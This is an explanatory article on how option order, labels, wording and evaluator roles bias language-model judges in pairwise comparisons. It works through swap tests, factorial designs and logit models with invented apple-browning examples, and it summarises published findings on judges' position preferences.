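# How prompt framing, evaluator roles and option labels change the pairwise judgements of language models

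## How a language model compares two options

A language model judge is a language model used to evaluate texts or other options. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two options in the same prompt and names the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of three ways to use a judge, along with scoring a single answer and grading an answer using a reference solution. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Model judges have since become common wherever human raters are slow or expensive.

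The verdict can also depend on the order of the options, what the prompt calls them, the wording of the question and the role assigned to the judge, none of which has anything to do with the options' quality. A single verdict cannot show whether the model prefers one answer or is responding to its position or label, because every prompt has to put one option first and call it something. Readers nevertheless usually take "the first answer is better" as a preference between the two answers.

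### Where people use it

The most visible use of pairwise judgements is ranking AI models. Several models answer the same questions, a judge compares their answers two at a time, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into one strength per AI model. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice. If two AI models have strengths a and b, the judge picks the first one's answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of AI models. Remeli and Hardt compared 12, which make 66 pairs per question, so they needed roughly 30,000 comparisons for 492 questions.

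Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes a current ranking of this kind in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For the ranking, called GDPval-AA, models produce files for 220 professional tasks, and one judge from a panel of three compares two submissions at a time. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

Judges also produce training data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a main application. In this method, a model writes two replies, a judge picks one, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a use after training, in which a judge picks the best of several candidate answers before the user sees any. People may never read the individual verdicts used in training, so a judge's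 bias towards one slot could go unnoticed for a long time.

The options can be things other than answers to questions. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated screening job applications by having a judge choose between two summaries of the same person's résumé. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) the options include jokes, and in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) they are descriptions of possible states of the world. A judge could also compare two products or two school essays.

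### The parts of a prompt

Suppose a user asks how to keep cut apples from turning brown. One answer recommends lemon juice and the other salt water. The best-known prompt for comparing two answers like these is the "impartial judge" template of Zheng and colleagues. It begins with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the question and the answers.

| Part | What the template contains |
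|---|---|
| Evaluator role | The model should act as "an impartial judge" |
| Criterion | Which assistant follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail |
| Warnings | Order, length and the names of the assistants should not influence the verdict |
| Answer format | A short comparison first, then a letter in double square brackets: A or B for the better assistant |
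| Tie option | The letter C |
| First slot | The lemon juice answer, with the label "Assistant A" |
| Second slot | The salted water answer, with the label "Assistant B" |

A slot is a place in the prompt that holds one option, and a label is the name the prompt gives that option. In this template, each label always appears with the same slot. If an experimenter swaps the two answers, the salted water answer moves to the first slot and also becomes "Assistant A", so the experimenter can't tell a tendency to choose the first slot from a tendency to choose the letter A. The letter is also both the name of an answer and the text the judge has to write to choose it.

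The two answers can be renamed "Article 14" and "Article 52" while their texts, their slots and the user's question stay the same. The headings change, and so does the answer format, because the judge now has to reply with "14" or "52". The instructions also change, because the original ones use the word "assistant" throughout and the new ones have to ask for the better article. Moving from "Assistant A" to "Article 14" therefore replaces a noun as well as an identifier. A cleaner comparison keeps the noun and swaps the numbers, so that the lemon juice answer is Article 14 in one prompt and Article 52 in the next.

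Both numbers are neutral labels, meant only to tell the options apart, and neither gives any information about apples. Whether a label is neutral depends on the material, though. If the two texts were provisions of a real statute, "Article 14" would refer to a particular provision, which the judge may have learnt something about in training.

Most of these parts are optional. Zhou and colleagues kept the impartial judge but cut the instructions to a few lines, named the options "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", and allowed no tie. Remeli and Hardt assigned no role and asked the judge whether it was more confident that answer 1 or answer 2 was correct. *Incoherent Values?* uses "Option A" and "Option B" and allows no tie. In one version the judge reasons before giving its verdict, and in the other it does not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares values a person might hold and offers a third choice that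 gives both values equal weight. The tie option matters because, without it, a judge with no grounds for choosing must still name an option, and the order or the labels may determine which.

### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, small units such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. When the verdict on the apple answers is due, the probabilities might be 0.55 for A (lemon juice), 0.42 for B and 0.03 for C (the numbers are invented). The program that runs the judge can either take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With greedy decoding, lemon juice wins every time. With random draws, it would win about 55 of 100 runs of the same prompt, so a different verdict on a second run is not enough to show that a change in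 the prompt caused it.

Recording only the verdict also hides how close the decision was. Suppose new labels move 0.08 of probability from A to B. In the apple example, B would then lead by 0.50 to 0.47, and the greedy verdict would flip. If A had started at 0.95, the same shift would not have changed the verdict. So an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that the labels had no influence, and a changed one may come from a small shift between two close options. Researchers therefore have good reason to record the probabilities where the model's provider reveals them, as Zhou and colleagues did for the five most likely tokens. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that in 92 of 120 comparisons, an average of the possible judgements, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than the most probable judgement.

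When the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, as the "impartial judge" template requires, the probabilities at the verdict depend on that explanation. If the explanation ends by praising lemon juice, the probability of A may be 0.99. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, spread its probabilities less widely when it explained first. In pairwise choices on one benchmark, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. A probability of 0.99 after one explanation does not mean that the judge would choose lemon juice in 99 of 100 fresh runs, because a different explanation might end by praising salted water.

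### Procedure invariance

Anyone who trusts the verdict from a single prompt relies on procedure invariance, a principle from decision research that equivalent ways of asking should give the same answer. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) defines it as the requirement that strategically equivalent methods of eliciting a preference yield the same order of preference. Models of rational choice assume procedure invariance. If it fails, the options have no single ranking for the answers to reveal.

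People violate the principle too. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence, including an experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other, a long shot, offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Choosing and pricing should both reveal which bet a person values more, but for many of these gamblers they gave opposite results.

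Slovic separates procedure invariance from description invariance, which requires that a preference not depend on how someone describes the options. The two are hard to separate in a prompt, because a label is part of both the description of an option and the format of the reply. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, use "procedure invariance" to cover order, labels, framing (the wording of the question) and whether the prompt asks for reasons. Their task was close to pairwise judging. The prompt presented a reference set and two other sets of items, and asked which of the two was closer to the reference set or, in the other framing, farther from it. They warn that someone who relies on one prompt may conclude that one job candidate is more qualified than another because of how the prompt was built. Asking the model does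 not rule this out, since GPT told them that the order and labels of the sets would not influence its answer, and their experiments showed that they did.

A judge's preference should not depend on the order of the options. Suppose a judgement is scored 1 if the judge prefers the option in the first slot, −1 if it prefers the option in the second, and 0 for a tie. Swapping the options should then reverse the sign and leave a tie unchanged. Feng and colleagues use this condition to check a judge's consistency.

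### Which changes may rightly matter

The principle covers only equivalent ways of asking, so applying it requires deciding which ways are equivalent. Changes to order or neutral labels clearly qualify, since swapping the two apple answers, or their article numbers, adds no information about either answer. Changes in wording need more care. The templates for comparing values in *Mind the Gap* use "should take priority" in one version and "should take precedence" in another, and it is hard to see why the answer should differ. If an equivalent change alters the verdict, that is a presentation effect. The clearest case comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where some choices are between two identical investment portfolios. Because the content is the same, any consistent preference must come from the position or the label.

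A new criterion can rightly change the verdict, because the judge is then making a different judgement. If the question becomes which method suits someone with a citrus allergy, salted water should win, whatever the earlier verdict. Artificial Analysis deliberately uses this in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Judges compare submissions separately on the quality of the analysis and on how professional the presentation is, so the same pair can correctly receive opposite verdicts. True information about an option can also be a good reason to change a verdict. For example, a note that slices treated with lemon juice turned brown within an hour in a kitchen test is evidence on the user's question.

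Whether an influence on a judgement is improper depends on the criterion the judge is given, and prompts do not always make this clear. Zhou and colleagues told the judge to disregard the language in which an answer was written. Favouring English answers is an error under that instruction, but without it a judge might reasonably favour the language the user can read. Zheng and colleagues told the judge to ignore length but also to consider depth and level of detail, which longer answers tend to have more of. A judge that prefers the longer answer under that prompt may be making an error or following its instructions, depending on what the extra words contain.

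An evaluator role can be hard to classify as either a surface change to the prompt or a change of criterion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses some prompts that tell the model it is a professional comedian and others that do not, and treats this as surface variation because the task is still to choose the funnier joke. But comedians may laugh at different jokes from their audiences, and if the role implies a comedian's taste, it changes the criterion. The role of "impartial judge" is less likely to change the criterion because it implies no particular taste.

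The word "badge" also has two senses. It may mean an identifier, like the number on a competitor's shirt, or an endorsement, such as "Editor's choice" or "Checked by a food scientist". Replacing the identifier "Badge 27" with "Badge 63" should change nothing, so a verdict that follows the number is a mistake. An endorsement is a claim about the option, and if the claim is true and relevant to the criterion, the judge has reason to give it some weight. How much is less clear, particularly when the judge can read the answer for itself. Experimenters often attach endorsements at random, so they give no information about the answers, but the judge usually has no way of knowing that. A verdict that follows such an endorsement shows that it influenced the judge, but calling that influence a mistake requires further argument.

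## How to separate position, label and wording effects

The usual check on a pairwise judge is the swap test, which runs the same pair in both orders and compares the verdicts. Suppose the judge picks the lemon juice answer when that comes first and the salted water answer when that comes first. The verdict clearly depends on presentation, but in the "impartial judge" template the label stays with the slot when the answers are swapped, so the test can't separate the effect of position from that of the label. Much of the research has the same problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Summary A" for the first summary in one prompt and "first response" in another. Both names stay with the slot, so the paper's swap tests measure position and label effects together. The distinction matters in practice because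 renaming the options could remove a preference for the letter A but not a preference for the first slot.

### Four combinations of order and label

To separate position effects from label effects, an experimenter has to change the order of the answers and their labels independently. With two answers and two labels, this gives four prompts. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its method for correcting judges on these.

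| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | Change from the base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A: lemon juice | B: salted water | None |
| Relabelled | B: lemon juice | A: salted water | Labels only |
| Reordered | B: salted water | A: lemon juice | Order only |
| Swapped | A: salted water | B: lemon juice | Order and labels |

The ordinary swap test uses only the base and swapped prompts. Comparing the base prompt with the relabelled one isolates the label effect, because lemon juice stays in the first slot and only its letter changes. Comparing the base prompt with the reordered one isolates the position effect, because lemon juice moves to the second slot but keeps the letter A. The names for these changes vary between papers, so it is safer to check the prompts themselves. Li and colleagues, for example, describe the swapped prompt as a swap of "ID tokens" (the letters), although each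 answer also changes slot.

Models can differ in whether they follow an option's label or its position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless identifiers. A version of Cohere Command chose "RV" almost regardless of its position, while Grok 3 always chose the first identifier.

### A model of the two effects

A simple model shows what each comparison can recover. It uses the logit of a probability P, which is ln(P / (1 − P)). The logit is 0 when P is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The Bradley–Terry model sets the logit equal to the difference in strength between two options. Adding one term for position and one for the label gives

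logit P(judge picks i) = d + b·p + l·t

Here d is the difference in the judge's assessment of the two options, positive if it favours i. The variable p is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and t is +1 if i is labelled A and −1 if it is labelled B. The sizes of the position and label effects are b and l.

Let i be the lemon juice answer, with the invented values d = 0.4, b = 0.8 and l = 0.3. This judge mildly prefers lemon juice, strongly favours the first slot and slightly favours the letter A.

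| Prompt | p | t | Logit | Probability of lemon juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +1 | +1 | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Relabelled | +1 | −1 | 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Reordered | −1 | +1 | 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.7 | 0.33 |

For any two of these prompts, half the difference between their logits is the effect of what changed, and half their sum is the combined effect of everything that stayed the same.

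| Prompts compared | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Base and swapped | b + l = 1.1 | d = 0.4 |
| Base and reordered | b = 0.8 | d + l = 0.7 |
| Base and relabelled | l = 0.3 | d + b = 1.2 |

The ordinary swap recovers the judge's preference correctly but gives only the total of the two presentation effects, 1.1. Reordering the options with their labels attached isolates the position effect, but it overestimates the preference (0.7) because lemon juice was labelled "A" both times.

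A small total can also hide large effects. If the judge leaned towards the first slot by 0.8 and towards the letter B by the same amount, the two effects would cancel and the judge would pass every ordinary swap test. Renaming the answers "Article 14" and "Article 52" might then remove the label effect and expose a strong position effect.

Three of the four prompts are enough to solve for d, b and l, so the fourth can test the assumption that the effects add up. Under that assumption, the results from the base, reordered and swapped prompts give a predicted logit of 1.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.9 for the relabelled prompt. If the observed logit differs from 0.9 by more than chance would produce, the effects do not simply add up.

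Separating these effects requires probabilities, or enough repeated runs to estimate them. The label changes the probability that the judge picks lemon juice by 11 points when lemon juice is first and by 14 when it is second. Verdicts from greedy decoding alone don't show this effect, because the judge picks lemon juice in both the base and relabelled prompts and salted water in the other two.

### Telling order from quality

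Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit a model of this kind to whole sets of comparisons. Each judge k has a score s for every option, and

logit P(judge k picks i over j) = s_i − s_j + a·b_k

where a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second. The difference between the scores does the work of d. The model has no label term, so if the first option is always "A", b_k includes the label effect and would be 1.1 for the judge in the apple example. Each judge gets its own order term, which seems wise given how much judges differ. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position term from swapped pairs for three judges and got about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with negative values favouring the second slot.

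Some sets of comparisons cannot separate the order term from the scores. Suppose a tester compares ten AI models with one baseline model and always puts the baseline first. If the baseline keeps winning, the reason may be that it is strong or that it comes first. Setting the order term b to zero and raising the baseline's score by b would predict exactly the same verdicts, so more comparisons of this kind could not distinguish the two explanations.

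Cai and colleagues prove that the data determine both the scores and the order term exactly when two conditions hold. First, the comparisons must connect all the options, directly or through other options. Second, at least one closed loop of comparisons must have a nonzero total. To calculate the total, go round the loop from option to option, adding 1 whenever the option you leave came first in that comparison and subtracting 1 whenever it came second. The shortest loop with a nonzero total is one pair shown in both orders, which has a total of 2. If the comparisons connect all the options, one such pair is enough in principle.

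A loop of three options can be used to estimate the order effect b even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose X comes before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z. Adding the logits for X over Y and Y over Z, then subtracting the logit for X over Z, cancels the scores and leaves b. This works only if the order effect is the same for all three pairs, which can't be checked from these three comparisons alone. Showing every pair in both orders takes twice as many comparisons, but it is safer because it gives a separate estimate of b for each pair.

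The effect of a feature is harder to separate when the feature is always part of the same option. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot separate a judge's bias toward such a feature from the quality of the options that have it. For example, if a judge gives every elaborate answer a bonus, adding that bonus to the answers' quality scores and setting the bias to zero predicts the same verdicts. In 48 real sets of judgements, every possible size of bonus fitted the data equally well. The position effect can be separated because the order can vary while the pair stays the same. For other features, Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose creating the same kind of variation, for example by showing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version.

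An experimenter can separate a model's preference for a label from its preference for an answer by reassigning the labels for each prompt. If the lemon juice answer is "Article 14" in every prompt, a preference for the number 14 will look like a preference for lemon juice, however often the experimenter changes the order of the answers.

Cai and colleagues also show that how one combines the two orders matters. Averaging the probabilities from the base and swapped prompts, 0.82 and 0.33, gives 0.57. Averaging the logits gives 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. The gap grows with the order effect. With b + l = 3 and the same preference, the average probability would be only 0.52. Under their model, the average probability is still above 50% for the preferred answer, but it makes a judge with a strong order effect look almost indifferent.

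### Counting the outcomes of a swap test

Most studies report verdicts instead of logits. When the judge is allowed to declare a tie, Zarei and colleagues sort each swapped pair into one of four outcomes: the same answer wins in both orders (C); the same slot wins in both orders, so the winning answer changes (B); the judge declares a tie in one order only (U); or it declares a tie in both (T). The table applies their formulas to invented counts for 200 pairs, judged with two prompts.

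| Quantity | Formula | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | C | 110 | 90 |
| Same slot twice | B | 40 | 20 |
| Tie in one order only | U | 30 | 60 |
| Tie in both orders | T | 20 | 30 |
| Reversal rate | B / N | 20% | 10% |
| Total order disagreement | (B + U) / N | 35% | 40% |
| Winner coverage | C / N | 55% | 45% |
| Overall order consistency | (C + T) / N | 65% | 60% |
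| Reversals among pairs with no tie | B / (B + C) | 27% | 18% |

Prompt 2 halves the reversal rate, but the judge's verdict now changes with the order on more pairs than before, because it often declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-5-mini when they added a tie option. A low reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of ties. High consistency is not enough either, since a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. If the prompt allows no tie, U and T are zero, so the reversal rate and the winner coverage add up to 100%.

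The reversal rate also does not show which slot the judge favours. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that a common measure of bias in multiple-choice tests, the unevenness of a model's choices across letters, is the product of how often answers change with the order and how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. The result also applies to pairs. Suppose one judge reverses on 40 of 200 pairs, always in favour of the first slot, and another reverses on 80, with 60 going to the first slot and 20 to the second. With no ties, both choose the first slot in 60% of all verdicts, but the second judge gives unstable verdicts on twice as many pairs. The share of verdicts that go to the first slot is therefore a poor substitute for the reversal rate, and a study should report both.

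A judge that picks the same answer in both orders may still be wrong. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open-weight judges on pairs with a known better answer. When the judges chose the same answer in both orders, they were right 60–69% of the time. When they changed their choice, the verdict from the original order was right 47–51% of the time, which is close to chance. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of correctness for these judges.

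### Running the same prompt twice

With random draws, some verdicts change even when the prompt does not. In the apple example, two runs of the base prompt would disagree 30% of the time and two runs of the swapped prompt 44% of the time. A run of the base prompt and a run of the swapped prompt would disagree 61% of the time, mostly by chance. Even a judge with no preference and no bias, which picks each answer half the time, would name different winners in half of all swap tests.

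The exact-repeat control measures this chance variation by running the identical prompt again, preferably in both orders. With two possible verdicts, subtracting the average disagreement between repeats (37% here) from the disagreement between orders (61%) leaves 24%, which is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, 0.82 and 0.33. If the order made no difference, the remainder would be zero, apart from sampling error.

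Setting the temperature to 0 may make this control unnecessary in some set-ups. The temperature governs how randomly the program chooses among the possible tokens, and 0 should amount to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Shaik and colleagues ran their judges on their own hardware with greedy decoding and repeated 100 prompts. No verdict changed on repetition, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so all of those changes can safely be attributed to the swap.

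Judges on a cloud service are less predictable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The way the service runs the model probably causes this. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and a service that processes many users' requests together may change that order between runs. Ayyagari did not test this explanation. If a swap test changes 8% of verdicts, that could be a real order effect in one judge and only run-to-run variation in another.

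Some models also offer no way to turn the randomness off. Zarei and colleagues could not set the temperature for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-OSS-120b sampled its reasoning randomly whatever setting they requested. When they added a tie option to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed which summary it preferred in 24.4% of the cases where it named a winner both times, compared with 1.6–2.6% when they repeated identical prompts. For GPT-OSS-120b, the preference changed in 16.7% of cases with the tie option and 12.0–14.9% with identical prompts. The new wording clearly affected GPT-4o-mini, but most of its apparent effect on GPT-OSS-120b was chance.

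A temperature of 0 can also magnify small effects. When two options are close, a slight shift caused by the wording flips the verdict every time, whereas at a higher temperature it would barely change the mix of verdicts. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this in Qwen3.6-27B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation between identical calls but nearly quintupled the variation due to wording. They also tested their method on byte-identical prompts that they treated as different wordings. With two runs per prompt, the usual calculation gave a wording effect of 0.041, although the true effect was zero. After they corrected for chance, the estimate was −0.005.

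Repeats are just as necessary when a summary score stays the same. Satla and Nagaraj gave models multiple-choice questions and changed the labels, the order or nothing. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so relabelling probably accounts for some of the 11 but not all. This is a single example that Satla and Nagaraj picked out after collecting the data, but an AI model's win rate in pairwise judging can likewise stay the same while many of the individual verdicts change. That matters to anyone who uses those verdicts to train a model or choose an answer.

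Repeating each comparison once gives a fair estimate of the average noise across many pairs, but a poor one for any single pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials per question with two OpenAI judges. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

### Wording, and effects that depend on each other

Running both orders and averaging the logits removes position and label effects but not wording effects, because a wording can favour the same answer in both orders. Suppose one wording of the question adds 0.5 to the logit for lemon juice and another subtracts 0.5, perhaps because "works better" and "is the better choice" have different associations. After averaging over both orders, the judge in the apple example would still seem to prefer lemon juice by 0.9 with the first wording and salted water by 0.1 with the second. The only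 remedy is to try several wordings. Even then, the average depends on which wordings the experimenter thought of, whereas two answers have only two possible orders.

The effects can also depend on each other, which statisticians call an interaction. The invented probabilities below show an extreme case.

| Probability of lemon juice | Lemon juice first | Lemon juice second |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
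| Wording 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The judge follows position strongly in every prompt, but averaging hides this. The probability of choosing lemon juice averages 0.5 for each wording across the two orders, and 0.5 for each order across the two wordings, so neither wording nor order seems to have an effect. Changing one factor at a time would also miss the pattern. Starting from wording 1 with lemon juice first, where the probability is 0.8, changing either the order or the wording lowers it to 0.2. Changing both returns it to 0.8, although the two separate drops would suggest a further fall.

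Real interactions are milder, but they can still reverse a conclusion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) varied the order and the letters of survey answers independently. When the usual letters were replaced with ones that are about equally common in written English, the models' answers depended substantially more on position. A test of the position effect that used only "A" and "B" would have understated it for other labels. Zarei and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt: allowing ties and having the judge write notes on each summary first. For GPT-OSS-120b, with the article placed before the summaries, the notes raised total order disagreement from 32.8% to 40.9% when ties were not allowed, but lowered it from 19.1% to 11.4% when they were. They ran each combination only once, but both differences exceed the spread of about 5 points they found when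 repeating a simpler prompt with this judge.

To detect every interaction between features, an experimenter needs a full-factorial design, which tests every combination of them. The four prompts for order and label are the smallest example. Brucks and Toubia's experiments had five features with two versions each, which *GYROval* (2026) describes as a 2^5 design with 32 prompts. Feng, Meng and colleagues tested each wording in both orders, which lets them divide the total disagreement between verdicts exactly into parts due to wording, order, the interaction between the two, and chance variation between identical calls.

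Separating these effects takes many runs. Every new feature with two versions doubles the number of prompts, and each prompt needs repeats. In their temperature experiment, Feng, Meng and colleagues used 48 wordings, two orders and four repeats at each of three temperatures. For just 40 pairs of answers, that came to 46,080 calls per judge.

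## Which position the judge favours

Two studies that first appeared in 2023 established that the order of the options can change a judge's verdict. One was by Zheng and colleagues, who wrote the "impartial judge" template. The other, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, showed that the order can also change how AI models rank against each other. Zarei and colleagues note that the judges in these studies most often preferred the first answer. Later work has found strong preferences for either position, sometimes in the same judge.

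In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks. They repeated a sample of the prompts three times at a temperature of 1 and concluded that chance did not explain the position effects of the more capable judges. The length of the answers had little influence on position effects. The same judge could favour the first slot on some tasks and the second on others.

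### The slot next to the article

Zarei and colleagues found one factor that affects which position a judge favours. They had four open-weight models summarise each of 200 articles from the Guardian's science pages, published between July and October 2025. This gave six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs in total. Four judges compared every pair in both orders and had to name a winner.

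Differences in length would have hidden any effect of position. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons. Zarei and colleagues therefore set a target of 10% of the article's word count and used a program to send back any draft that missed it by more than a tenth. After that, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and winning summaries averaged only about one word longer than losing ones.

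The judges saw each pair in two layouts, with the article either before or after the two summaries. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same position in both orders of the summaries.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Article last: first slot twice | Article last: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
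| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The reversal rate for a layout is the sum of its two figures. It ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. One of the seven is weak evidence, because GPT-OSS-120b with the article last favoured the second slot by only 12 pairs out of 1,200.

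These figures don't separate the effect of position from that of label. But three of the four judges switched which side they favoured when the article moved, and a fixed preference for the first slot or the letter A can't explain that, because moving the article changes neither the slots nor the letters.

The judge's lean can be split into a part that moves with the article and a part that stays constant. The net lean in each layout is the first-slot figure minus the second-slot figure, so it is positive if the judge favours the first slot. The constant part is half the sum of the two net leans, and the part that moves with the article is half their difference.

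| Judge | Net lean, article first | Net lean, article last | Constant lean | Pull towards the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +51.3 | −18.3 | +16.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.7 | −25.6 | −16.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.8 | −31.8 | −14.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | +13.3 | −1.0 | +6.2 | 7.2 |

All four judges are biased towards the article, including GPT-4o-mini, the exception in the count of seven out of eight. GPT-4o-mini also has a constant bias towards the second slot (or the letter B), which outweighs its bias towards the article when the article comes first. Two judges have a constant bias towards the first slot and the other two towards the second, so the direction seems to depend on the judge, at least for this prompt.

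It is unclear why a judge would favour the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long prompt. If that held for these prompts, judges would favour the other summary, because the one next to the article is always in the middle.

The preference for the slot nearer the article may also be easy to reverse. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to the layout with the article last, GPT-4o-mini declared a tie in only 0.5% of its verdicts, but its share of first-slot verdicts rose from 37% to 59.5%, so it now favoured the slot farther from the article.

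### How strongly Claude Haiku 4.5 prefers the second slot

The prompts in *BayesJudge* also put the source text before the two summaries, so a general bias towards the summary nearer the source would favour the first one. However, all three judges tended to favour the second. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection in which 16 systems summarise 100 news articles, and ran each pair in both orders at temperature 0. The judge could answer A or B, or C for a tie.

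The paper uses an unusual denominator for its percentages. It counts only the pairs on which the judge's verdict, whether a winner or a tie, changed between the two orders, and calls these "biased samples".

| Judge | Biased samples | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other | Second slot as a share of biased samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 87% |
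| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | 48% |

The "other" pairs are presumably those with a tie in one order only. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini have similar figures in the last column but very different counts. If each judge saw all 1,000 pairs, Haiku reversed its verdict on about 80% of them, GPT-4o-mini on 30% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 11%. Haiku would have given the same verdict in both orders on only 92 pairs.

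The estimated position terms (−2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) put the judges in the same order. The log-odds of the first option winning include twice the position term. If two summaries are equally good and ties are set aside, Haiku's odds of choosing the second are therefore e^4.7, or about 110 to 1, which is a probability of 99%. The probability is 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

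Haiku's reversals also can't all come from pairs that people considered equal. Eight human raters scored the same summaries, and a rater gave both summaries in a pair the same average score only 15% of the time.

Claude Haiku 4.5 probably does not favour the second option in every setting. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models, including Haiku 4.5. Haiku's own figure could therefore be no higher than 0.06, even if the other two scored zero. The tasks and measures differ from those of *BayesJudge*, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a judge that chose the second option on four pairs in five would be unlikely to score so low.

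In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found an even sharper contrast between two tasks. They asked six small judges which of two school texts was easier to understand, and which of two student essays was better. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reversed its judgement, it chose the first slot 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% of the time for the essays. For two of Mistral's Ministral models, the figures were 89% and 2%. Only the two Gemma models, from Google, favoured the first slot on both tasks.

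The pull towards a source text doesn't explain this either. In the essay prompt, the article that the students had read comes before both essays, but four of the six judges favoured the second essay. The prompts also place the question differently, before the school texts but after the essays. Since the task, the texts and the layout all changed together, the comparison can't show which caused the switch.

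A published figure for a judge's position bias is therefore a poor guide to its bias on a new task, or even on the same task with the parts of the prompt reordered. Finding out which position a judge favours requires testing it with the prompt and kind of material that will be used.

### Whether stronger judges remove the effect

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studies the effects of replacing a judge with a better one. It compares four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Its position test uses LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges.

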